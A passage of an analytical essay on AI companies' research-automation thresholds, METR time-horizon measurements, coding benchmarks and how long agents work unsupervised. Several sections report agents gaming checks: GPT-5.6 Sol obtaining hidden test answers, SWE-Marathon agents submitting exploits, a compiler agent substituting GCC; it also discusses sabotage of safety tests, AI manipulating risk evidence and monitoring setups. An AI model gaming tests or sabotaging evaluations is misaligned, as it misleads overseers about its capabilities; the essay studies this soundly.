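| Anthropic, 2026: replaces all research staff, or progress doubles | Both | Ambitious security projects, monitoring of all critical AI development, systematic alignment tests |
| OpenAI, High: a mid-career assistant for every researcher | Faster progress | Stronger security controls |
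| OpenAI, Critical: fully automated AI research | Both | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

Crossing a threshold now commits Anthropic to less than it did in 2025. The earlier policy included a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies determine how fast AI develops. It still promises to delay development in some cases, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI says it thinks being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. But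 it fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI's halt sounds stricter, and the company's handling of cybersecurity risk suggests how it might work. In September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that it would release the model with stronger safeguards. The 2025 framework calls for a halt at that threshold too, but only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that it considers adequate. The framework may also change soon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising it.

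### How a company decides that a model has crossed

The simplest method is to give the model a set of research tasks and score the results. This works until models do so well that the scores no longer distinguish between them. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had reached this point by the summer. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence. It also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

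An outside evaluator can help but still depends on the company for most of its information. When METR (2026) assessed the research ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release, it relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It ran only a few tests of its own, over ten working days.

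Another method is to ask staff whether an AI agent could replace a junior researcher, which they should know if they work with both. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 case that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the case and found that the survey provided little evidence. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and said its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

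With so few answers, a single one can affect the result. If a company asks 20 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace an entry-level colleague and all 20 say no, up to 14% of all staff might still say yes, at 95% confidence. A larger sample would narrow that range, but it wouldn't correct the error if employees misjudge the model in the same direction. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

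Companies can also measure how much of their work AI does. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Claude may have led mostly the easier projects, so the figure doesn't mean that it had replaced a quarter of the researchers. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so it already depends on AI to measure how much work AI does. Its policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, companies take seriously the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own risks. Nothing suggests that this happened here, and an ordinary error in the ratings is much more likely.

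The growth is striking, though the level is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The forecast assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already leads, which is doubtful if researchers delegated the easiest parts first.

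Anthropic's threshold now depends on the pace of progress, so the company has to measure that too. In August it reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, says that METR had access to the private version of Anthropic's report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In its published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they hadn't.

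The measurements are too imprecise to settle a dispute this narrow. According to Mowshowitz, METR's later assessment put progress at roughly twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, so the true figure could be above or below the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

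On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner notes that the company based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because the policy lets Anthropic act on an acceleration it expects as well as one it observes. Relying on expectations has an advantage, because by the time results prove that research has sped up, the research is already done. But outsiders can't judge the decision, because Anthropic hasn't published its forecasts.

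The decision also came before one of the main precautions was due. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, with a target date of 1 January 2027. It finished another precaution early, announcing in October that its automated search for ways around its safeguards had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons with its public bounty programme.

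OpenAI's threshold may be even harder to apply. A critique published in May 2026, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that OpenAI has no working definition of a "generational" improvement and doesn't say how many months "several" means. It also says that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 listed an external evaluator for every tracked danger except self-improvement. The critique proposes stopping development when an independent body finds that a model's 50% time horizon has passed two months. That threshold would be easier to check, but it would measure success at tasks, which is only part of a researcher's job.

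### What "entry-level" can still mean

A human junior developer's skills tend to improve together, so the job title is a good guide to what the person can do. It is a much less reliable guide to what an AI agent can do. Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, which hardly any new hire could do, while Narayanan and Kapoor were still arguing in August 2026 that agents couldn't do open-ended AI research.

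Full replacement of a researcher is a poor warning sign because an agent's skills can be uneven. A researcher's job might consist of ten kinds of task, each taking four hours a week. If an agent does nine of them almost instantly but can't do the tenth, it has not fully automated the job and stays below the entry-level threshold. But the researcher can now spend all 40 hours on the tenth kind of task and finish up to ten times as much work. In practice she would gain less, because she would have to check the agent's results and wait for experiments to run. METR made a similar objection to Anthropic's February report, which did not account for AI substantially speeding up AI research before fully automating it.

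OpenAI's wording works better for this because it compares the model's impact with an assistant's, so strengths can make up for weaknesses. But the comparison with 2024 is difficult, because researchers who have worked with agents for two years can only guess how much they would get done without agents.

Neither kind of threshold fits sabotage well. An agent needs every skill a job requires before it can replace an employee, but it may be able to do harm with only the skill it is best at. An agent that can't plan a month of research may still be able to slip a flaw into a safety test. Another agent could speed up research greatly and still lack the skill to hide sabotage.

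The 2025 threshold also required more than junior-level ability, which covers only well-specified tasks. An entry-level researcher learns from colleagues over months and notices when a task makes no sense. Opus 4.6 could therefore have junior-level ability and still fall short of AI R&D-4. This difference matters when citing the frameworks in support of the junior-level argument.

"Entry-level" also describes how a company treats someone. A new hire has limited access, and colleagues check their work before anyone relies on it. This meaning still fits an agent with uneven skills, because the company decides what the agent may do and who reviews its work. By this standard, an AI that leads a quarter of a company's research is no longer entry-level, even if it still lacks some of a junior employee's skills.

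## How long a task can agents complete?

The junior-level argument assumes that an agent can finish software tasks that take a skilled person several hours. METR has tested this since 2025 by estimating the time horizons of leading models. By its estimates, the longest time horizon rose from a few minutes in 2023 to more than a working day in early 2026. By then, METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the best models.

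### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a particular kind of file from a list of four, takes a person three seconds. A nine-minute task is to find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty while keeping all its functions.

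METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent. According to *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they earn extra for speed or success, and they fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run out of time after eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average five. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates.

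The agent then attempts each task several times (six in METR's current procedure). A program scores each attempt, and METR converts the score into a success or failure. Where a task allows partial credit, METR sets the pass mark at about the level a person would reach.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Using the logarithm means that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. The formula can be written as:

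probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Both h and β come from fitting the curve to the agent's results. When t equals h, the fraction in brackets is 1, so the probability is one half whatever β is. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

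### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour. Putting 80% and 1 hour into the formula gives a β of about 0.56. For a task that takes a person 4 hours, t / h is one third, and one third to the power 0.56 is about 0.54. The predicted chance of success is therefore 1 / (1 + 0.54), or about 65%.

The curve also predicts 34% success on a 40-hour task. An agent with a 12-hour horizon can therefore sometimes complete much longer tasks, and it may still be unreliable on shorter ones.

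Many employers would want 99% reliability, but a 99% horizon calculated from this curve would mostly reflect the choice of formula. In this example it comes to 11 seconds. If the 80% horizon were 2.4 hours instead of 1 hour, the 99% horizon would be about three and a half minutes, or 18 times as long. The shape of the curve matters just as much. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a curve like that of radioactive decay, in which the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that curve would put the 99% horizon at about ten minutes.

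METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them would require many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. Faulty tasks would also distort the result. If two tasks in a hundred had a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent would score only 98%.

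An agent's success rate is 50% on tasks as long as its horizon, but it may be quite dependable at some of them. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For a safety assessment, it would help to know whether the tasks an agent can do dependably include any harmful ones.

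### The record so far

METR expanded its tasks to 228 in January 2026 and estimated many of the horizons again. The table combines its earlier and later figures.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon, first set of tasks | 50% horizon, revised set | 95% interval, revised set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | | |
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
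| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

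Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With later models added, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period on both the original and revised task sets. But growth has sped up. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days on the original set and 131 on the revised set. For those released since 2024, it is 109 and 89 days. Doubling every 196 days means growing nearly fourfold in a year, while doubling every 89 days means growing about seventeenfold.

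The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its tasks, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR then had only 14 tasks. A few easy or hard tasks in that range could change the estimates considerably.

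The shortage of tasks is now worse among the longest ones. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer and estimated the rest. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she didn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally.

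The trend is more reliable than any single figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were systematically too long or too short by the typical difference between one person's time and another's. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that many people fail is harder than it appears from the successful times alone. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, but this possible bias remains untested.

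Even with a steady doubling time, some doublings can also reflect more improvement than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's formula with a more flexible one and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises with task length roughly as METR assumes, so this objection applies less to recent growth than to growth around 2023 and 2024.

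The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has also widened. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. *METR Time Horizons* raises the possibility that measurement noise has inflated the recent 50% figures. The gap would also widen if agents had made real progress on long tasks without becoming much more reliable.

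### Three answers for one model

Reward hacking can distort a time horizon even more than a shortage of tasks. In 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

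METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

None of the three ways of scoring cheating attempts is satisfactory. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, when it may have cheated only because that was quicker. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several long tasks, which matter most for a model this capable. METR concluded that none of the resulting numbers was a robust measurement.

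METR still judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was reasonable, but it meant relying on the trend when the measurement that should have tested it fell short. METR also points out that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different time horizon in another harness. Whether such cheating shows that a model is misaligned is a separate question from how capable it is.

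The dispute matters less for the junior-level argument than for forecasts of AI progress. The lowest of the three estimates is more than a working day, and the lower end of its interval is five hours. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore meets the first premise however METR counts the cheating, at least on tasks like METR's.

### Measurements of the newest models

METR published a new set of tests in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

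Progress has therefore been faster than people close to the subject expected. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance to anything above about 40 hours, or one work week. If the horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours, or a month of work, by about the middle of 2027. Kwa and colleagues had projected that this would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The mid-2027 estimate assumes that progress doesn't slow down, and the 40-hour figure it starts from is secondhand.

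The models showed weak judgement in the same tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers can train a model on millions of programming problems that a computer can mark, but research ideas take longer and cost more to mark.

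Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both newer than GPT-6 Astra, have the highest scores on an index in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tried them and four other models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Because the tasks came from a research organisation, the result is better evidence about whether models could replace Epoch's staff than about whether they could fix a bug.

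### What a new hire could do

METR says its two-hour tasks are best understood as work that would take two hours for someone with little or no context, "like a new hire or freelance contractor". Someone who already knows the project might be much faster. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on a small set of changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and two and a half hours.

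METR's tasks are well specified, as junior-level work is, and the people it times work without help on projects that are new to them. This makes the time horizon less impressive as a measure of professional work but more relevant to junior-level ability. The people METR times are experienced in the profession, however. A true junior would probably need longer for the same task, so a horizon measured in juniors' hours would be longer than the one METR reports.

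METR's long tasks are like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand agents could solve them at the same time. A time horizon also doesn't measure what a new hire learns over months on a project, because the agent starts each task afresh.

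### Code that passes the tests but shouldn't be merged

The tasks are tidier than most work because they have clear goals and a program can score the result. A developer often has to find out what the customer wants or deal with a system that changes while she works on it. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 such sources of messiness and found that, at a given length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But agents were improving at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks, which is evidence that progress isn't confined to tidy problems, though even the messiest tasks could be scored automatically.

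Another weakness of automatic scoring is that it usually checks only whether the code works. A maintainer also cares whether other people can understand the change and whether it follows the project's conventions. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the pull requests that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. Maintainers merged a larger share of the agents' changes that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, though most of those changes were routine.

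Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark to measure the gap directly. The benchmark, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a project's maintainer would merge the agent's change. The agent works alone on one reported problem in a real codebase. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines tests the agent can't see with criteria written by maintainers. The criteria cover whether the change behaves correctly, whether it breaks anything that worked before, and whether its style fits the project.

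Cognition launched a new version of its benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, on 27 October 2026. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The score is not necessarily the share of changes that a maintainer would accept. Cognition also chose hard problems, so the score probably understates how well agents do on everyday ones. Still, the model is far from satisfying maintainers on this benchmark, even though it can do a week's work on another test.

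How much this gap limits the possible damage depends on who reads the code. A maintainer who rejects clumsy changes will also catch some harmful ones, and an agent would need to write clean, conventional code to get a backdoor past her. But if nobody reads a change before it goes live, the change only has to work, which is what the automatic tests measure.

### Shorter horizons inside AI companies

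Naam (2026) makes the harshest criticism of the time horizon in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. When he compares the same models in both sources, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

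Naam obtained the 26.7 hours by converting scores on Epoch's index into time horizons; METR did not measure it. Horizons can also exaggerate a difference in success, because the curve is so flat. On the curve in the worked example, a model with a 33-fold shorter horizon would succeed about 36% of the time on a task where the benchmark predicts 80%, which is a big drop but far smaller than 33-fold. Some of the tasks staff gave the models may also have been impossible, an objection Naam answers in an addendum.

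Even so, the internal data support the other evidence that agents do worse on real work than on tests. Naam's figures matter to a company that wants to hand its work to an agent, because it needs the agent to succeed nearly every time. A high success rate matters less for assessing possible damage. An agent with a 36% chance of completing a harmful task is dangerous if it runs where nobody will notice the failed attempts, or if hundreds of copies are running.

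### Projects that would take a person weeks

METR has few tasks of about two working days or longer, so other researchers have built longer ones. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set agents 20 projects that they estimated would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. One project is to write a compiler that turns code in the programming language C into a program a computer can run, and another is to build a working spreadsheet application. The agent sees some tests while it works, but the final grade depends on stricter hidden tests, with no partial credit.

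Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each project, for 1,300 runs in total. No combination succeeded more than 30% of the time. This is compatible with a time horizon of about half a day, since the curve in the worked example predicts success rates of 34% on 40-hour tasks and 12% on 400-hour tasks. The agents also had only 2 to 10 hours for each project and weren't told how long they had. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

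Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 526 failed runs from part of the benchmark. In 42% the agent submitted code that didn't work, in 31% it ran out of time, and in 8% it stopped too early. Almost all the failures showed signs that the agent hadn't checked its work properly. Agents also got stuck repeating themselves, and one made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Claude Code's success rate was 42% in the runs with the least repetition and 3% in those with the most.

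Agents tried to exploit the checks in 13.8% of runs and submitted work containing an exploit in 10.2%. The hidden checks caught all 132 of these submissions, so none counted as a success. Weaker checks might have passed many of them and made the agents look more capable than they were, the same difficulty METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates ranged from 26% of runs for GPT-5.5 to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. They are minimum figures because the audit could find only exploits that left a trace.

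Agents do better when a project has an exact specification. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI, agents have to reproduce existing programs, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. Epoch concluded in April 2026 that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks, although no model has fully solved the benchmark. The agent can check the existing program to find out what the new one should do, so it never has to decide what a customer would want.

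Agents' weakness on long projects mainly limits the kinds of damage that take months of work, such as steering a research programme. But adding a flaw to a safety test might take a skilled person only an afternoon. Since late 2025, tasks of that length have been within the best models' 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time.

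## How long do agents actually work without a person?

An agent that can do an afternoon's work may not be left to work alone for that long. The best public data on this come from Anthropic, which can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. In ordinary use, the agent usually stops within a minute. In a few documented projects, agents worked for days, but experts had prepared those projects carefully and a computer could check most of the results.

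### Most turns are short

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median length was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable.

One turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025, and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. That cutoff then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. A typical session has about four turns, so roughly one session in 250 would include a 45-minute turn if such turns were spread evenly. The real share is probably smaller, because someone with an ambitious project is likely to have several in the same session.

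The increase was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out, and Anthropic concludes from this that models could already work alone for longer than people let them. This is plausible, since users' trust tends to grow gradually. The comparison between these turns and METR's time horizons is weaker evidence, as Anthropic acknowledges, because time horizons don't measure how long a model runs. A faster model also shortens turns without giving the user any more control.

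Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Agents also stop on their own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. About a third of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 12% were to get a password or other access. These pauses help prevent honest mistakes, but a misaligned agent has no reason to ask before doing something its user would not allow.

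Experienced users approve more actions automatically and also interrupt more often, partly because of the product's settings. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so newcomers who never changed the settings looked cautious. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which uses an automated check instead of approval prompts, the default on most of its plans. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. In the older data, even experienced users had turned off all approvals in only a little over 40% of sessions. Turns are therefore probably longer now than the February figures suggest.

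### Experts give agents more room

A follow-up study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), counted actions instead of minutes. It covered about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. When the agent made most of the planning decisions as well, it took about 16 actions per message.

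People who knew the subject well let the agent do more between messages. Messages from users whom Claude rated as experts, based on the transcripts, typically led to 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Long stretches of independent work therefore come from experts as well as careless beginners. Experts may be better at spotting a bad result, but they also have more to check each time.

Operating software, which includes deploying it and running live systems, grew from 14% to 21% of sessions over the seven months. This matters for safety because a command on a live system can take effect immediately, whereas someone normally has to merge a pull request before it takes effect.

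More complex work also gets less supervision. Anthropic had Claude judge whether people were involved in nearly a million actions that agents took through its public API. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The argument that junior-level ability is enough to raise safety concerns depends on agents doing demanding work with little oversight in the same session, and these figures suggest that the two tend to go together.

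Across all tasks, 73% of actions appeared to have a person in the loop. This figure is probably too high, because Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. But customers may also review the work later in ways that Anthropic can't see. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, and many of those may have been harmless, since sending an email to a customer counts as irreversible.

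### Projects that lasted for days

The longest documented projects are mostly in mathematics. In these projects, agents formalise a known proof, which means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step.

| Project | Duration | Agents | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler (Anthropic, early 2026) | Two weeks | 16 | One researcher wrote the tests and changed the set-up when agents got stuck |
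| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic, August 2026) | 11 days | Dozens | A researcher occasionally set priorities |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run (Anthropic, published November 2026) | 28.7 hours | 1,000 | Staff supplied milestones and some proved results, then gave no direction |
| Classification of finite simple groups (Axiom Math, published October 2026) | 24 days | Dozens | Engineers and mathematicians supplied a plan and directed the agents |

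Anthropic's agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 30,000 intermediate theorems while formalising a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who directed them, sent occasional instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and no code beyond a one-line statement of the goal. The agents did much of the checking among themselves. They usually checked that a statement was true before any of them tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out another's mistake, and the second agent dropped its planned approach.

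The agents were poor at predicting how long their work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major step would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening. A supervisor who timed her visits by that estimate would have arrived too late to influence the step. The eleven days are also the total run time rather than time without supervision, since Peng evidently followed the work closely enough to set its priorities.

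The agents in the second run worked with less human involvement. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof without a researcher steering them. The only messages during the run were 19 automatic reminders of the time left. The agents still worked under a good deal of automated oversight. Each was in a sandbox without internet access, a classifier checked every command and edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the agents' actions.

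Axiom Math's project was larger and involved more people. It formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the work produced 43.1 million lines of Lean and exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published proof. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), names 31 contributors and includes the initial blueprint they gave the agents, so this was closer to managing a large team than to leaving agents alone for 24 days.

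A group led by Tsinghua University in Beijing has worked on parts of the same proof with a system called FormaTheoria. The system's longest single run lasted 9.17 days, according to 韩 (2026) in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. But it pauses when something is doubtful and refers the question to a person.

The software project is the closest to a developer's ordinary work. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes how 16 agents running on Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler over two weeks for just under $20,000. No single agent worked for the whole two weeks. Carlini used a simple loop that started a new session whenever an agent finished one. Each new session began without memory of the earlier ones and relied on notes in the project's files. There were nearly 2,000 sessions, so the average session lasted less than three hours even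 if all the agents worked day and night.

The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system, but the code it produced ran less efficiently than code from GCC, a long-established compiler, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. The agents also failed to write one component and used GCC for it instead, which Carlini describes as cheating. Late in the project, new features frequently broke old ones. Agents left alone also wasted some of the run time by spending hours running tests.

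### Why ordinary work is harder to leave alone

All these projects had an unusually good way to check the work. Lean rejects a proof if a single step doesn't follow, so an agent finds out quickly and reliably whether it has succeeded. Carlini had to build a similar check out of tests, and he spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He warns that the check has to be nearly perfect, or the agent will solve the wrong problem.

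Transcripts of everyday work often contain no firm proof of success, even when the sessions seem to have gone well. In the follow-up study of Claude Code, Anthropic looked for hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved changes that matched the request. It found such evidence in 28% to 33% of sessions run by users with at least intermediate knowledge of the subject, though more than 90% of those users' sessions seemed at least partly successful.

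The projects also depended on experts who knew how to organise the work. Early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's research group at Columbia University that records which statements depend on which. The second run did not use Prove2Me, but Martin explains that the agents received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the approach and 47 proved results from the first run.

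Carlini had to step in when all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while trying to compile Linux. Each fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes. He wrote a new test that used GCC to compile most of the files, so each agent could look for errors in a different part. The test relied on GCC as a finished, correct compiler to compare with, and a developer at a web shop has no such version of her own software.

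Companies also choose which projects to publicise. Anthropic discloses some of its failures, including the early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem. Martin reports that staff had to stop or restart more than half of the 100-agent runs that shared one machine, because the machine ran out of memory, storage or processing power. But without a count of all the projects that people left running for days, nobody can work out how often such projects succeed.

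Some businesses already leave agents running for hours on work that is harder to check. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes agents working unattended at Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer. Because this is marketing material, it is evidence that the practice exists, but not that it is common or works well. For the argument about junior-level ability, though, the quality of the work matters less than the opportunity to do harm. An agent that runs overnight on a badly specified task may produce poor software, but it has as many hours to do harm as one that produces good software.

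### More code than people can read

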